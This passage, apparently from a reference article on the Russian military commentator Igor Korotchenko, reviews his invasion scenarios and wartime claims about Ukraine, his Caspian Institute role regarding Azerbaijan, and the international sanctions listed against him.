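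Kaliningrad also has no large transport aircraft of its own, so the missiles would have to come from elsewhere, and Russian troops would first have to capture an airfield. Russia tried something similar at Hostomel, near Kyiv, on 24 February 2022. Helicopters landed paratroopers on the airfield, but Ukrainian troops and artillery prevented the transport aircraft from landing after them.

The advance to the Suwalki corridor makes surprise harder still. Freeman left Russia's ordinary ground forces out of her calculation because they appear in Western think tanks' scenarios for invading the Baltic states, and using them could make surprise less likely. She also assumed that NATO would have no time to help Sweden, which was not then a member. Under Korotchenko's plan, Russia would attack NATO territory at almost the same moment, so the allies would be fighting from the start.

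In 2010 Korotchenko expected the armament programme to pay for 20 more An-124s, but Russia built none of them. Freeman credited the military district around Moscow with six usable An-124s and 27 Il-76s, which could together lift about 2,070 tonnes in one trip. The 20 extra An-124s, at 120 tonnes each, would have added 2,400 tonnes and more than doubled that lift.

The no-fly zone would also have had large gaps at low altitude. The 400 km figure is the advertised range of the S-400's longest-range missile against high-flying aircraft. Because the Earth is curved, a radar 20 metres above the ground can detect an aircraft flying at 100 metres only within about 60 km. Russia could extend that distance with radar aircraft, but Korotchenko had expected it to buy only two or three new ones under the whole programme.

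The political ending has fared worst. Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022 and became a member in March 2024.

### The war in Ukraine

On 24 February 2022, the day the invasion began, Korotchenko published an article that explained its purpose. The account of it in the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/581* (2022) is a paraphrase, and some of the wording, such as "non-government-controlled areas" for the separatist regions of Donetsk and Luhansk, is surely not his. He argued that Russia had to demilitarise Ukraine because it threatened those regions, Russia and its own population. He listed four military aims:

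- to deprive Ukraine's forces of centralised command and control;
- to disable its network of military airfields;
- to destroy its air-defence positions;
- to destroy its operational-tactical missiles, which can hit targets well behind the front.

The list is close to the Defence Ministry's statement that day, which announced strikes on air defences, airfields and other military infrastructure. As with his 2010 aircraft forecast, Korotchenko reported the official plan accurately.

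He set no deadline, so these are aims rather than a dated forecast, but two years later Russia had damaged all four targets without eliminating any of them. On 25 February a Ukrainian missile hit the Russian air base at Millerovo. Ukraine's commanders kept enough control of their forces to retake most of the Kharkiv region that September. Enough Ukrainian air defences survived to keep Russian aircraft from flying freely over the country, and in August 2024 Ukraine's air force began flying American-designed F-16s.

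The Council of the European Union also said, without giving dates, that he had called for Russia to "denazify" Ukraine and for the two countries to unite in what he described as a "historical fraternal union", and that he regarded Ukraine as part of a larger "Russian world". These views go well beyond the four military aims, because a union would require control of the Ukrainian state, whereas Russia could in principle destroy an airfield network and leave.

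Mikhail Khodaryonok, a reserve colonel and military journalist like Korotchenko, took a different line on the same channel. Khodaryonok had served on the General Staff, and three weeks before the invasion he warned in *Nezavisimoye voyennoye obozreniye* that Russia could not expect a quick victory and that Ukrainians would not welcome its army. On 16 May 2022 he told the Rossiya 1 talk show *60 Minutes* that Russia's position would get worse and that practically the whole world was against it. Two days later he returned to the programme and said that talk of a Ukrainian counter-attack was greatly exaggerated.

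It is unknown whether anyone put pressure on Khodaryonok. His first appearance shows that a guest could contradict the official account on air in the spring of 2022, and his second suggests that continuing to do so was difficult. This affects how much weight to give Korotchenko's commentary. A guest may well believe the answer that a programme makes much easier to give, but his giving it is weak evidence that it is true.

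### The Caspian Institute

Korotchenko is also general director of the Caspian Institute for Strategic Studies. In that role he has commented on Azerbaijan, whose leadership he praised in 2023 and 2024. His praise did not conflict with his support for Moscow at the time. Azerbaijan had bought many Russian weapons, and Russian peacekeepers in Nagorno-Karabakh did not stop it from retaking the region from its Armenian authorities in September 2023.

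The two loyalties became harder to combine after 25 December 2024, when Russian air defences damaged an Azerbaijani airliner that then crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people. In June 2025 two Azerbaijani brothers died after Russian police detained them in Yekaterinburg. Azerbaijan responded by arresting staff of the Russian state news agency Sputnik in Baku. Korotchenko's position during the dispute is unconfirmed.

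The source of the institute's money matters for Korotchenko's other work because TsAMTO publishes figures on Azerbaijan's arms imports. A reader of those figures would want to know whether anyone in Azerbaijan helps to pay for the institute.

### Sanctions

Of the two authorities whose sanctions dates are firm, the European Union acted first. It listed Korotchenko on 8 April 2022, in a package that added 216 people and 18 organisations, and cited his television appearances, social media posts and article of 24 February. In the same package it listed Pavel Gusev, his successor at the Public Council, but described Korotchenko as the council's current chairman.

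Britain followed on 21 April under the urgent procedure in its law. According to the notice in the Government of Jersey's *Financial Sanctions* (2022), this procedure let a British minister sanction someone quickly if an ally had already done so for similar purposes and it was in the public interest. In Korotchenko's case the ally was the EU. The British notice lists his posts almost exactly as the EU had, so the outdated chairmanship probably came from the EU listing.

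An urgent listing lapses after 56 days unless the minister extends it or confirms that the case meets the ordinary standard. Korotchenko's 56 days ended on 16 June. Lursoft's copy of the British list records a change to his entry around 14 June. The entry now has a second statement of reasons, which cites his "numerous interviews and statements" in support of policies that threaten Ukraine. Britain probably added this statement then to make the listing permanent.

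OpenSanctions records six more governments that have sanctioned him:

| Authority | Date of listing | Stated reason or legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 8 April 2022 | support for actions and policies that undermine Ukraine |
| United Kingdom | 21 April 2022 | at first the EU listing; later his own interviews and statements |
| Switzerland | unconfirmed | the EU's reasons, almost word for word |
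| Australia | unconfirmed | "Russian propagandist" and former council chairman |
| New Zealand | unconfirmed | council chairman and magazine editor |
| Canada | unconfirmed | Special Economic Measures Act |
| Ukraine | unconfirmed | Ukraine's sanctions law |
| Monaco | unconfirmed | freeze of assets |

The eight listings did not each come from a separate investigation. Britain initially relied on the EU, and Switzerland copied the EU's text. But Australia seems to have checked Korotchenko's biography, since only Australia calls him a former chairman.

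Britain first imposed an asset freeze and a travel ban on him. On 21 March 2023 it added a ban on trust services, which stops British firms from setting up or managing trusts for him, and on 9 April 2025 it disqualified him from acting as a company director. Neither step implies that he had a trust or a company in Britain.

Korotchenko works in Moscow for a Russian audience, so the sanctions probably affect him mainly by restricting money from abroad. The EU's asset freeze also forbids Europeans to make funds available to him, directly or indirectly. This includes payments to his magazine's publishing house, which he alone owns, so a European company could not lawfully buy an advertisement there. It is less clear whether the ban covers payments to TsAMTO, which he directs but whose ownership is unconfirmed. OpenSanctions shows no American listing for him, so East View, the American company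 that sells TsAMTO's publications, is less restricted.

Both businesses have kept going. TsAMTO published its estimate of the world arms trade in 2025, and *Natsional'naya oborona* was still publishing articles in 2026.
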